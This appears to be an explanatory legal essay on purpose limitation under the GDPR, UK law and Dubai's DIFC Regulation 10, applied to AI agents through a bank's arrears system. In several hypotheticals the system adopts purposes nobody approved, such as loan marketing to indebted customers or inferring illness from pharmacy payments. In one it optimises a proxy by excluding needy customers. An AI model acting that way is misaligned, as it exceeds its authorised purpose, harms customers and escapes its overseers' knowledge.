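# Purpose limitation and human-approved objectives for automated decision systems

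## What is a processing purpose, and how does it differ from a system's objective?

Purpose limitation is a rule of data-protection law. An organisation that collects information about people must decide beforehand why it wants the information, and must not later use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the Dubai International Financial Centre all have a version of the rule in force. Much else in data-protection law depends on it, because nobody can judge whether an organisation holds too much data, or keeps it too long, without knowing what the data are for.

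The rule was developed around databases, which do nothing until somebody queries them. Much current software works differently. An automated decision system is software that makes or materially shapes decisions about people, with or without human review, and it may have learned from past cases which facts to weigh. An AI agent, usually built on a language model, plans and carries out several steps towards a goal using tools such as a database query or an email account, without anyone having to specify those steps in advance. It is then unclear how far the organisation's original reason for using the data still describes what happens to that data. Resolving this requires distinguishing "purpose" from "objective", which ordinary speech treats as near-synonyms.

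### The two parts of the rule

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets out the rule of purpose limitation. Organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", which they must set in advance. They may not then process the data further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Public-interest archiving, research and statistics get favourable treatment, subject to safeguards.

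*Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, explains in detail when a purpose is specified, explicit and legitimate. The Working Party was the EU's independent advisory body on data protection, and it was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive with almost the same wording. A purpose is specified if it is detailed enough to show which processing it covers and which it doesn't; "marketing purposes" or "future research" alone will usually fail this test. To make a purpose explicit, someone must express it, no later than the moment of collection, so that staff, regulators and customers all understand it the same way. It cannot exist only "in the minds of the persons responsible for data collection". A purpose is legitimate if it complies with the law as a whole, including employment and consumer law.

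The second part forbids only incompatible further processing, so an organisation may sometimes adopt a new purpose if it passes the compatibility test in Article 6(4). The Working Party counted every operation after collection as further processing, including storage and use for the original purpose. No step inside a running system is therefore exempt from the compatibility requirement, although most steps will obviously meet it.

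The Working Party also wrote that when a privacy notice is misleading or inconsistent, one has to determine the actual purpose from the facts and from what customers could reasonably expect. For software, this means that both the statement of purpose that management approved and what the system does with the data are evidence of the actual purpose.

### Where the rule came from

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, adopted two early resolutions on electronic data banks. The 1973 resolution, on the private sector, barred the use of stored information for other purposes without "appropriate authorisation". The 1974 resolution, on the public sector, allowed a change of purpose if a law explicitly permitted it, a competent authority granted it, or someone amended the data bank's rules. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot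 and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019), the United States set out Fair Information Practices in the same decade, but applied them seriously only to government and credit reporting. European legislators extended them to business in general.

In 1980 a group of government experts led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby produced the *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy market economies. Under the guidelines, an organisation specifies its purposes by the time it collects data. It limits later use to those purposes or to others that are not incompatible with them and that it specifies "on each occasion of change of purpose". The only exceptions are the consent of the person concerned and the authority of law. The OECD (2013) kept this wording when it revised the guidelines. Convention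 108, the Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in 1981, applied the principle to both the public and private sectors. The GDPR's incompatibility wording comes from the treaty's phrase "in a way incompatible".

The German Federal Constitutional Court gave the rule a constitutional basis in its census judgment of December 1983. The census statute would have let municipalities use people's census answers to correct their registers of residents. The court struck down that provision but let the census go ahead with changes. It reasoned that people who cannot tell who knows what about them, and for what use, will stop acting freely, and it derived from the constitution a right to "informational self-determination". A legislature that compels people to hand over data must therefore specify the purpose precisely, and the state may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes not yet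 determined. The court made a partial exception for statistics, which by nature serve many uses, but asked for compensating safeguards. It also observed that no data are trivial under automatic processing, because what a fact reveals depends on what other data it can be combined with.

Later instruments changed little. The 1995 directive added the word "explicit", and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000 and binding since 2009, uses the phrase "for specified purposes" in its data protection article. Throughout this history, the drafters expected that somebody would change purposes, whether a person who consents, a parliament that legislates or an authority that gives permission. The OECD's word "occasion" implies that the change happens at an identifiable moment. Purpose drift is a gradual move from one purpose to another without anyone's decision, so it has no such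 moment.

### Purposes and means, objectives and proxies

In data-protection law, a purpose is what an organisation wants to achieve by processing personal data. The means are the data, tools, software and steps it uses to achieve that purpose. Smuha (2025), in *AI Meets the GDPR*, calls purposes and means the "why's" and the "how's".

European Union law defines the controller as the natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body that, alone or with others, determines the purposes and means of processing. The OECD's 1980 definition was similar, a party "competent to decide about the contents and use of personal data". The British version of Article 5 now ties purpose limitation even more closely to the controller, because later use is compared with "the purposes for which the controller collected the data".

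A controller can let a contractor choose the non-essential means of processing, such as the hardware or the transfer protocol. The essential means include decisions about which personal data to process, whose data to process, how long to process them and who may receive them. According to Smuha, a contractor who makes these decisions becomes a controller too.

Engineers instead speak mainly of a system's objective, which is what the system is built, trained or instructed to optimise or bring about. In a trained model, the objective is typically a number that training raises or lowers. In an AI agent, it may be a sentence of instructions. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that a system adopts on the way to its objective. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Most objectives are proxies because data seldom records what people care about directly.

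The two vocabularies overlap enough to cause trouble. Bird & Bird's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance from the European Data Protection Board (the Working Party's successor), explains purpose by way of the "anticipated outcome", and an engineer could describe an objective in the same words. Smuha discusses a bank that buys a trained model to predict default before it grants loans, and gives the bank's purpose as "calculating the risk of default". That seems a level too low. Nobody calculates a risk of default for its own sake. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and the calculation is how it finds them. (The EU's AI Act has yet another term, "intended purpose", for the use that a provider intends for its product.)

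A purpose is different from an objective. Many objectives, some of them bad, can serve one purpose, and the same computation can be used for unrelated purposes.

### A bank and its repayment plans

Suppose a bank approves a system "to offer affordable repayment plans to customers in arrears", and suppose that its privacy notice has named this purpose since the customers opened their accounts. (Without that second assumption, even the repayment plans might need a compatibility assessment.) One can then describe what happens at four levels:

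1. The approved purpose is to offer affordable repayment plans to customers in arrears.
2. The objective, as the developers set it, is to maximise the share of plans that customers keep for six months.
3. A subgoal of the system is to estimate each customer's income.
4. A new purpose appears when the system ranks the same customers for loan marketing.

The objective is only a proxy for the approved purpose, since it measures the share of offered plans that customers keep for six months. Suppose 1,000 customers are in arrears. If a system offers them all plans and 600 keep them, it scores 60 per cent. If a second system offers plans only to the 400 customers with the steadiest wages and 360 keep them, it scores 90 per cent, even though 240 fewer people complete their six months. The customers it leaves out are probably the ones for whom affordability mattered most. Nobody has used data for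 a new purpose in the ordinary sense, but a regulator who followed the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party and looked for the actual purpose behind the published one might doubt whether this is still a system for offering affordable plans.

Estimating income, by contrast, follows almost logically from the approved purpose. Nobody can judge whether a repayment plan is affordable without some idea of what the customer earns, and a customer who asks for a plan would expect the estimate. The Working Party's simplest illustration is a shop that delivers a weekly box of vegetables and uses the customer's address and bank details each week for delivery and payment. That use is plainly within the purpose and needs no analysis. The income estimate is close to this case. It is a means to the approved purpose, even if no bank employee thought of it and the system arrived at it on its own.

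Although the estimate is only a means, it is still profiling under the European Union's definition, which expressly covers predictions about a person's economic situation. The GDPR's data minimisation rule also limits the bank to the data that the purpose requires. Salary payments into the account look necessary, but the customer's social-media posts do not. If the system used those posts to make the estimate more accurate, it would be deciding which personal data to process. That choice is an essential means, so it belongs to the controller.

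The marketing list serves a different purpose, even though it covers the same customers and may use the same income figures. Knowing who might buy a loan doesn't help the bank make repayment plans more affordable. A simple check is to ask whether a step would still be useful without the approved purpose. If there were no repayment plans, the bank would have no use for the income estimate, but the marketing list would be as useful as before. This check is a rule of thumb, not part of the law, and it fails when a step serves two purposes at once.

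A change of purpose is not automatically unlawful. The Working Party asked for further analysis when the vegetable retailer wanted to send vouchers for its own dairy products or pass customers' details to a neighbouring butcher, and it left the outcome open in both cases. Smuha is stricter about a similar case, calling the reuse of a delivery address for marketing a "straightforward example" of incompatibility. The bank's position looks worse than either retailer's because it would be using evidence of people's money troubles to sell them more debt.

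### Hard cases in between

Some steps are harder to classify than the income estimate or the marketing list. Suppose the system sorts customers by how likely they are to pay if the bank simply presses them. This would fall within the purpose if management had written "to manage arrears", but it probably falls outside "to offer affordable repayment plans". Whether a step counts as a means or a separate purpose therefore depends on the wording, which gives organisations a reason to draft broadly. The Working Party accepted an "overall purpose" as an umbrella for related operations, but warned controllers against using one broad purpose to justify activities only remotely connected with it.

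A new use of personal data may also be incompatible with the original purpose even when it is meant to help the customer. The bank's system might notice heavy spending on alcohol and refer the customer to a support service. In a similar example from the Working Party, a supermarket searches its loyalty-card records for customers who buy a lot of alcohol or fatty food and sends them leaflets with health advice. The regulators found this hard to reconcile with the original purpose of selling groceries, partly because the supermarket labelled people as high-risk without telling them.

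The hardest case is illness. Card payments to pharmacies and clinics may well help predict missed instalments, which makes them useful to a system that maximises kept plans. One can reasonably argue that this use is still a means, because someone about to lose wages through illness needs a smaller instalment, and a bank that foresees this can offer a plan the customer will manage to keep. But the European Union's definition of health data covers anything that reveals a person's health status, and a recital to the GDPR extends this to disease risk "independent of its source". Inferring illness from someone's shopping can thus turn ordinary payment records into specially protected data, as the German court's remark about trivial data suggests.

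The closest precedent is the Working Party's example of a department store whose software predicts from purchases which customers are pregnant and adapts its offers accordingly. The store had told customers it would use loyalty-card data for marketing, including special offers, and it did so. The regulators still found "a strong indication of incompatibility", mainly because of how the store processed the data and because it had not properly informed customers or obtained genuine consent. They found it much less problematic for a garden chain to time lawnmower discounts by purchase history when it explains how it does so and profiles only customers who have opted in.

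If that reasoning is right, sorting steps into means and purposes will not decide every case, since a sufficiently secret and intrusive means can make processing incompatible even when the stated purpose stays the same. One could argue that the real fault in the pregnancy case was unfairness, and that the regulators stretched purpose limitation to cover it. The Working Party itself gave this view some support when it reported that Britain and Greece tied the test of incompatibility to fairness, transparency and lawfulness. For the bank, the practical result may be the same on either view, provided that someone notices the inference. But a trained model can give weight to pharmacy payments without ever producing a value called "illness", in which case no one at the bank will have chosen to infer illness and the inference will not appear in the system's specification.

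## When does Dubai's financial centre allow a system to define its own purposes?

Under the laws described so far, a person or an organisation sets the purpose. Since September 2023, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own legislation and commercial courts, has also had a rule for software that defines its own purposes. The rule is Regulation 10 of the DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023), which supplement its 2020 Data Protection Law. A Commissioner of Data Protection enforces both.

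Broadly, a business may let a system define purposes within principles and limits that people have set, unless it uses the system for a certain kind of high-risk processing. This answer needs care because published summaries of Regulation 10 disagree on the point and the Regulation leaves some of its key terms undefined.

### Who answers for a purpose that nobody chose

Regulation 10 applies to any "System", meaning a machine-based system that operates autonomously or semi-autonomously and generates output from personal data. The system must be able to process those data "for human-defined purposes or purposes that the system itself defines, or both", so it can qualify without defining any purpose of its own. In a guidance footnote to the Regulations, the DIFC excludes software that humans control deterministically, because the Law already had provisions on automated processing. Regulation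 10 therefore doesn't cover a script that sends a reminder on the tenth day of arrears. It probably does cover the bank's repayment system from the earlier example, because that system has learned from past cases whom to offer a plan.

When a system determines its own purpose, it is unclear who is responsible as the controller, because the controller is whoever determines the purposes. The guidance acknowledges that the traditional concepts may not work where nobody is, strictly speaking, "in control" of the processing.

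The drafters instead based responsibility on authority and benefit. A "Deployer" is the person "under whose authority or on whose direction or for whose benefit" the system runs, or who benefits from its output, whether or not that person determines any of the purposes. Regulation 10 treats the deployer as a controller. An "Operator" is a supplier that runs or supervises the system on the deployer's direction. It counts as a processor, the usual term for a contractor that handles data on a controller's behalf. The guidance compares the system to an employee, whose actions the organisation answers for even when it did not order them.

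The bank is the deployer under this definition, so it can't escape liability by showing that the idea for the marketing list came from the system. However, the definition is rather too wide. A customer who receives an affordable repayment plan also benefits from the system's output, so a literal reading would make the customer a deployer, and hence a controller, which nobody can have intended.

### Three routes to a permitted purpose

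The decisive provision is Regulation 10.3.2(a). It forbids anyone to use a system, or make one available for commercial use, unless the system is "capable of Processing Personal Data only for purposes" that arise in one of three ways:

1. The purpose is "human-defined".
2. The purpose is "human-approved".
3. The purpose is "defined by the System itself", but "solely on the basis of human-defined principles" and also "solely within the limits of human-defined constraints".

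The repayment plans qualify under the first route because management wrote down that purpose before the system processed anything. The income estimate is a means to that purpose, so it does not have to qualify separately. According to the guidance, people must also have "hard coded" a human-defined purpose into the system so that it cannot change the purpose. This description fits awkwardly with an AI agent whose purpose is a sentence in its instructions, because the agent may be unable to edit the sentence but still able to act against it.

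The second route is less clear, because neither Regulation 10 nor its guidance defines "human-approved". The guidance sorts all purposes into "human-defined" and "self-defined", with no category for human-approved ones. The natural reading is that a purpose may originate anywhere as long as a person accepts it. Suppose the bank's system finds that customers whose wages stop tend to fall into arrears two months later. It proposes to look for stopped wages among customers who are still up to date, so that the bank can warn them. This is a new purpose, because it concerns people who are not in arrears and would be just as useful if there were no repayment plans. On this reading, the purpose is human-approved if a manager accepts the proposal.

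Regulation 10 does not say when approval must be given, but the phrase "capable of" seems to require it before processing starts. A system that can start without approval is capable of processing data for a purpose that nobody has approved. It would therefore matter if the manager only found out three weeks after the system had started.

A purpose that a human has approved can still be unlawful on other grounds. If a manager approved the loan-marketing list, its purpose would satisfy Regulation 10.3.2(a). But Regulation 10.2.1 keeps the Law's general principles in force, including purpose limitation, so the bank would still have to show that marketing loans is compatible with the reason it collected the data. Regulation 9, on digital marketing, would also require either consent or both an earlier sale or negotiation involving similar products and a chance to opt out.

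On the third route, the bank sets principles and constraints instead of approving each purpose. It might require any further purpose to help customers avoid arrears or get out of them. It might also restrict the system to the bank's own account records and forbid it to make inferences about health or promote credit. The system could then adopt the early-warning purpose by itself and start scanning accounts before any manager knew about it, but the marketing list would still be prohibited.

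Much depends on how precisely the bank drafts its principles. If its only principle were "to improve customers' financial position", a system could infer that a larger loan at a lower rate reduces monthly payments, and from that alone adopt loan marketing as a purpose. The guidance tries to prevent this by calling for an "exhaustive set of detailed principles", again hard coded and unchangeable. The Regulation itself requires only "human-defined principles". A bank could argue that one vague principle meets the letter of the rule, but this would be risky because the Commissioner applies the rule together with the guidance.

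There is some tension in the guidance, because the more exhaustive and detailed the principles are, the less remains for the system to define. In the extreme case, a "self-defined" purpose would be one that people had already defined in other words. Even then, the third route would differ from the first two, because possibly nobody would have the particular purpose in mind before the system used anyone's data for it, whereas under the first two some person does.

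### Two words that carry a lot of weight

The phrase "capable of" in the general rule means that the bank's system must be unable to process personal data for anything outside the three routes, even if it has so far kept to repayment plans. An agent with open access to the customer database could rank customers for loan marketing, so the rule, read literally, bars the bank from using that agent until some restriction removes the capability.

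Regulation 10 doesn't define "purpose", which is the other difficult word. If every subgoal counted as a purpose, an AI agent would define new purposes many times during one task. If only the organisation's ultimate aims counted, hardly any system would ever define one, and the third route would almost never apply. The check suggested earlier, whether a step would still be useful without the approved purpose, gives a sensible result between these extremes. Under it, the income estimate is a means and the early warning is a new purpose.

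But it also allows the system to infer illness from pharmacy payments, at least when the bank uses the inference only to set smaller instalments. The three routes do not prevent this because no new purpose has arisen, but other parts of Regulation 10 might. Systems that may affect people must follow five design principles (ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable), and the fairness principle requires designs to avoid or mitigate bias. The transparency principle requires the bank to be able to explain the processing "in non-technical terms", which will be difficult if no one at the bank has noticed the inference.

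### What customers and the Commissioner learn

When an application or website uses a system to process personal data, Regulation 10.2.2 requires the deployer or operator to give users a notice on first use. The notice must alert them to processing that humans do not initiate, control or direct, such as processing by a system "capable of defining further purposes for Processing on its own". It must also list the human-defined purposes, and "all human-defined principles" and "all human-defined limits" under which the system can define more. A customer of the bank would therefore read the rule against promoting credit, but might not read about early warnings, because the system might not have defined that purpose yet.

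The notice clause does not mention human-approved purposes. If a customer reads the notice in January and a manager approves the early-warning purpose in March, the clause does not oblige the bank to tell the customer. The Law's general duties to inform people may still require it to do so.

Any affected party may also request evidence of the algorithm that makes the system seek human intervention when processing might have an unfair or discriminatory impact. A similar duty covers processing that might breach Regulation 9. For example, a bank's system that started to assemble a marketing list without the required consent should stop and seek human intervention. The deployer may redact this evidence to protect its intellectual property, but must show the Commissioner the full version on request.

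Regulation 3 covers data processing generally, but it adds a duty that bears on the third route. Organisations must notify the Commissioner of their processing and explain its purpose, then notify again within thirty days if they start processing data differently from how they described. A new purpose presumably counts as a difference, so the bank may let its system start on one without asking first, but someone must find out in time to notify the Commissioner.

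### High-risk processing

Regulation 10.3.3 deals separately with systems that engage in high-risk processing and sets four conditions. The Commissioner must have established audit and certification requirements, the system must comply with them, and the deployer or operator must have appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer. Under paragraph (c), the system must also process personal data "solely for human-defined or human-approved purposes".

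This list omits the third route, and the word "solely" rules it out. In the general rule immediately before, DIFC used the same pair of terms and then added purposes "defined by the System itself". The best reading is therefore that the drafters omitted the third route deliberately, and that only the first two are available for this kind of processing.

A lawyer could still make two arguments against that reading. The first is that a purpose derived from human-defined principles is itself human-defined. However, the general rule presents purposes that the system defines as an alternative to human-defined ones, and the guidance also contrasts "human-defined" with "self-defined". The second, stronger argument is that, because "human-approved" is undefined, a manager could sign a blanket approval of every purpose the system will generate within certain limits. This would make the second route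 the same as the third, and paragraph (c) would exclude nothing. A reading that leaves a provision without effect is usually a bad one, so approval should mean approval of a particular purpose that the approver can identify. It would be better if the Regulation said so.

Paragraph (c) is more lenient than the general rule in one respect, because it concerns what the system does rather than what it can do. A bank could perhaps use a product for high-risk work even if the product can define its own purposes, as long as the bank switched that function off or set the system to propose purposes and wait for a decision. In the example, the system would send its early-warning idea to a manager and leave the accounts alone until the manager answered.

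The published summaries of these rules are unreliable. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that systems may process data only for "human-defined or approved purposes", which is correct for high-risk processing but omits the third route allowed by the general rule. Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* names all three routes in the general rule but leaves the purpose condition out of its list of additional high-risk duties, so a reader could easily conclude that the third route is always available. The official text joins the four high-risk conditions with "and", so all four must hold, but Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) joins them with "or". Mayer Brown also writes that human-defined purposes must prevail over system-defined ones. That would be a sensible rule, but it does not appear in Regulation 10 or its footnotes.

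The restriction's effect depends on what counts as high-risk. Regulation 10.3.3 refers only to sub-clause (a) of the Law's definition. Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) paraphrases that sub-clause as covering new technology and materially increased risk. Processing that is high-risk only under another part of the definition seems to stay under the general rule, with the third route open. The bank's system would probably fall under sub-clause (a), because it applies a learned model to people in financial trouble and might pick up signs of illness.

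The bank first makes this assessment itself. DIFC's data-protection authority stressed in its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024), a submission for an international regulators' prize, that organisations must assess whether processing is high-risk before a system comes into use. An organisation that wants to keep the third route therefore has a reason to assess the risk as low. A system in ordinary use might also define a purpose that amounts to high-risk processing, and it would then lose the right to define that purpose. The bank's constraints would have to rule out such purposes from the start, and Regulation 10.2.2(d) requires an assessment of the risk that a system's processing may become high-risk.

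### The Autonomous Systems Officer

Regulation 10 introduced the post of Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO). It describes the ASO only as having "the same or substantially similar competencies, status, role and task" as a data protection officer, who monitors an organisation's compliance with data-protection law and advises the organisation. The DIFC submission of 2024, made some nine months after the rule took effect, still listed the ASO's "job description" among the things an advisory committee would help to develop.

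Regulation 10 doesn't make the ASO responsible for approving purposes. The term "human-approved" doesn't specify which human, so a junior analyst who clicks "accept" would satisfy the literal wording. The comparison with a data protection officer suggests that a bank's ASO shouldn't approve purposes, because an ASO who approved the early-warning purpose would later have to check their own decision. A manager responsible for arrears seems a better choice, with the ASO checking that the manager understood what the system proposed and that the system waited for the manager's answer.

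### The proposals of 2026

DIFC (2026) consulted on amendments to the Regulations from 18 June to 18 July 2026, in Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026. Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026), a law firm's account of the paper, reports no change to the three routes or to the high-risk condition. It describes the amendments as a refinement that leaves the division of responsibility between deployers and operators unchanged.

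"Safety" would become a further design principle, and it would cover physical harm. Where a system works through a physical device, users would have to be able to get the notice through a common means of interaction such as a voice assistant. If no suitable code or certification exists yet for a type of system, the notice would have to describe the privacy measures in its design, and the Commissioner could request an impact assessment or convene a review body. (A new Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise outside accreditation and certification schemes.)

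ASOs would need regulatory, technical and organisational expertise beyond that of a data protection officer. Hadef & Partners warn businesses not to assume that their existing officer can take on the role. Organisations that don't need an ASO would still have to make someone internally responsible for oversight.

A proposed change to Regulation 10.2.2(b), which covers the contents of notices, could affect system-defined purposes. It would broaden references to "principles" into "policy frameworks". Hadef & Partners explain the change as a way to cite more kinds of governance document when describing how a system was designed, which suggests that it concerns the list of codes and certifications. But the same clause also requires the notice to set out the principles on which a system may define purposes. If the new wording applied there too, a bank might be able to point customers to a general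 policy where it must now state the specific principles.

The amendments do not appear to have become law. *DIFC Proposes AI Adequacy Protocol Shaping AI Governance And Opens Stakeholder Survey* (2026), published by the law firm Akin after the consultation closed, still treats the 2023 wording on the ASO as current. It describes a separate proposal by a DIFC advisory committee to sort AI systems into three risk tiers, partly by how autonomously they act. Systems in the upper two tiers would need an ASO, who could also serve as data protection officer. Akin notes that the proposal doesn't settle which party must appoint the ASO or how the tiers fit with the existing high-risk rule.

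### Enforcement so far

Regulation 10 has been in force since 1 September 2023. Its text contains no grace period, but the Commissioner seems to have allowed one in practice. Noqta, a website, gives 1 January 2026 as the start of full enforcement. The DIFC does not seem to have confirmed that date publicly, but it fits with Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025), a November webinar notice that refers to approaching compliance deadlines. The guidance barred high-risk use entirely until the Commissioner had issued certification requirements. Waystone reports that the certification framework has now been published.

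The Commissioner can fine organisations that break the Regulations, and people can complain about the outcome of a system's processing. Since 15 July 2025 they have also had a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the Law or the Regulations, according to Kennedys' *The Dubai International Financial Centre amends the Data Protection Law*. A customer who lost money because a bank's system pursued a purpose outside the three routes could therefore sue. No fine or judgment under Regulation 10 appears to be public, so for now a bank has to decide for itself how specific an approval must be.

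## Who sets the purpose under EU and UK data-protection law when a system chooses its own steps?

Unlike Dubai's Regulation 10, neither the EU GDPR nor the version the United Kingdom kept after leaving the European Union mentions purposes that a system defines for itself. The answer has to come from general rules that legislators wrote with people and organisations in mind. On the best reading of those rules, a system may come up with a new purpose, but an organisation has to adopt it, check it against the original purpose and tell the people concerned before the processing starts.

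### Why software cannot be the controller

Article 4(7) of the GDPR ends its list of who can be a controller with "other body". That phrase seems meant for organisations that lack full legal personality rather than for AI agents, and a controller's duties make little sense for software. A controller must answer customers who ask for their data, compensate people it has harmed and pay fines, but the bank's arrears system has no money and nobody can sue it.

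It is harder to say whether the bank has "determined" a purpose that none of its staff thought of. It probably has, because it chose to run the system, gave it the customer records and left it room to pick its own aims, although no European court seems to have ruled on the point. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats the question as one of fact. According to its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020), controllership can follow from the circumstances of the case, and a contract doesn't always settle it. The bank's lawyer could argue that determining a purpose means deciding on it, and that nobody at the bank decided to rank customers for loan marketing. But then the ranking would have no controller, and customers would lose every right that they can only exercise against one.

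A comparison with employees supports this conclusion. The EDPB presumes that an organisation controls what its employees do with personal data in the course of its activities, but an employee who takes customer records for private purposes can become a controller. A system can't become a controller, so the bank remains responsible even when the system departs from its instructions in a way that could make an employee one.

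A supplier can take over responsibility because it is a legal person. If the bank rents its agent from a software company, that company is normally a processor, but Bird & Bird note that a processor that decides on a purpose becomes a controller. If the company used the bank's customer records to retrain its own models, it would be the controller for the retraining, whatever its contract said. The supplier's role is less clear if it tunes its agent to look for sales opportunities on the bank's behalf. It then influences why the bank's data are used, and a regulator might treat the two companies as joint controllers.

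### Which choices an agent may make

The GDPR says little about how a controller may delegate decisions about the means of processing. The EDPB supplies the distinction between essential means, which only the controller may decide, and non-essential means, which the controller may leave to a contractor. Mayer Brown (2020) counts the choice of software and the security measures as non-essential. The EDPB's guidelines, as quoted in the National Law Review, also allow the controller's instructions to leave the contractor "a certain degree of discretion about how to best serve the controller's interests".

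The EDPB drew this line between two organisations. It doesn't directly govern a tool that the bank runs itself, because the bank is the controller for whatever the tool does. However, it does identify the decisions that a controller should be able to explain as its own. Applied to the bank's arrears agent, it gives roughly these results:

| What the agent does | Kind of choice | Who should settle it |
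|---|---|---|
| Checks salary payments before rent payments | Non-essential means | The agent |
| Writes a short script to calculate instalments | Non-essential means | The agent |
| Starts reading card payments as well as salaries | Essential means: which data | The bank |
| Opens the account of the customer's partner | Essential means: whose data | The bank |
| Keeps notes on a customer after the plan has ended | Essential means: how long | The bank |
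| Sends income figures to an outside translation service | Essential means: who has access | The bank |
| Ranks customers for loan marketing | Purpose | The bank, after a compatibility check |

The bank can list the permitted records, recipients and storage periods in advance and let the agent work within those limits, instead of deciding them separately for each customer.

The line between essential and non-essential means is harder to draw for agents than for ordinary contractors. The choice of software is a standard example of a non-essential means, but an agent that picks a tool run by another company also picks a new recipient for the data. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), describes calls to outside tools as partial outputs, which may carry personal data without the user or the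 controller noticing.

In another of the AEPD's examples, an organisation needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one employee. The purpose is the same either way, but downloading the list means processing data about every guest, including people with whom the organisation has no dealings. An engineer might not think this difference worth recording. The AEPD points out that a human assistant would face the same choice, and that the outcome depends on the design of the task and the instructions.

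### When a new purpose is compatible with the old one

An organisation can use data for a new purpose with consent, or under a law that permits the change to protect an important public objective. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a case of the second kind, in which a party to a Swedish civil case wanted an electronic staff register that a company had compiled for tax inspections. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the courts had to assess this change of purpose under Article 6(3) and (4) of the GDPR, which meant checking whether the disclosure had a basis in national law and was necessary and proportionate.

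Without consent or such a law, the controller has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4). The article lists five factors, but the list is not exhaustive. The leading judgment is the CJEU's *Case C-77/21* (2022), known as Digi after the Hungarian internet provider involved. After a server fault, Digi copied the details of many of its customers into a separate database to run tests and correct errors. It kept the copy for well over a year, until a hacker gained access and told the company.

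The CJEU held that purpose limitation doesn't forbid such a copy if the new use is compatible with the purposes for which the company first collected the data. Digi still broke a separate rule on storage if it kept the copy longer than the tests required. The Court also said that compatibility must be assessed only when the new purpose differs from the original one, whereas the Article 29 Working Party's view was that every operation after collection had to be compatible. On the Court's approach, the bank's income estimate needs no compatibility test because it serves the bank's original purpose.

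The first factor in Article 6(4) is any link between the two purposes. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Court in Digi found a specific link between the tests and the customers' contracts, since errors in the database could disrupt the service customers were paying for. The link in the bank's case is weak. Repayment plans and new loans both concern customers' debts, but selling a loan contributes nothing to a repayment plan, and a customer who accepts the loan owes more.

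The next factor is the context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned. An internet customer would expect the provider to fix its systems. Bank customers expect some advertising, which is the best point in the bank's favour, but few would expect the bank to use their missed payments as a sales lead. A customer in arrears has little choice about dealing with the bank, and the bank's privacy notice described the system as a way to offer affordable plans.

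The nature of the data also matters, especially whether they include special categories such as health data. Nothing in the case file suggested that Digi's copy contained sensitive data. Arrears records aren't a special category either, but they reveal more than a name and address, and the bank's position would be much weaker if the ranking used pharmacy payments.

The controller must then consider the possible consequences for the people concerned. The Court saw no sign that Digi's tests themselves had harmed customers. The marketing list could lead people who already struggle with debt to borrow more, possibly at a high rate. Some of them might be better off replacing several expensive loans with a cheaper one, but ranking customers by how likely they are to buy doesn't identify those people.

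Finally, the controller looks at safeguards. Article 6(4) gives encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as examples. These can help a great deal with testing but are of little use for marketing, because the bank has to know whom to contact. An easy way to opt out of marketing would help somewhat.

Four of the five factors count clearly against the marketing list, and only the context gives the bank any argument for it. The list is therefore probably incompatible with the original purpose, and the bank would need consent.

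A purpose that a system has proposed can also pass the test. The early-warning scheme from the discussion of Dubai, in which the system looks for customers whose wages have stopped, is closely linked to preventing arrears. Many customers would welcome a warning, and the bank could add a rule that staff use the result only to offer help. If the bank also used the result to cut people's credit limits, the consequences would change and the purpose might no longer pass.

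The compatibility test in Article 6(4) is the same whether a person or software proposed the new purpose. The fact that software suggested both schemes does not excuse the bank's marketing use or make the early-warning scheme less compatible with the original purpose.

Recital 50 of the GDPR suggests that a compatible new purpose needs no legal basis beyond the one that covered the original collection, but lawyers disagree about how far to rely on it. Lexxion's *CJEU Rules on Purpose Limitation and Storage Limitation* expresses regret that the Court did not settle the matter in Digi. A cautious bank would still identify a legal basis for each new purpose.

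### Telling people before the new purpose begins

A controller that intends to use data for a new purpose must inform the people concerned before doing so. The AEPD explicitly applies this duty to agents (it cites Article 13(2), but the duty is in Article 13(3)). The requirement to give notice first probably does more than any other rule to exclude purposes that nobody at the organisation knows about, because the bank can't tell its customers about a purpose it doesn't know about. If the early-warning scheme started without any manager's knowledge, as Dubai's general rule allows, the bank would already have broken the GDPR by the time a manager found out.

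The bank would have a weak defence if it argued that Article 13(3) applies only when the controller "intends" the further processing, and that it intended none. The GDPR also requires the controller to record its purposes and be able to demonstrate that it complies with purpose limitation, and a bank that doesn't know its system's purpose can do neither.

A more promising option is for the bank to announce from the start that it uses account data "to help customers avoid arrears or get out of them". The early warning would then arguably fall within the stated purpose, and the system could begin without a new notice. This comes close to Dubai's third route, where people set principles and the system works out purposes under them. Under the GDPR, however, the announced wording is itself treated as a purpose, so it has to be specific enough for a customer to understand what the bank might do,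 and "to improve customers' financial position" would probably be too vague.

### How regulators treat agents

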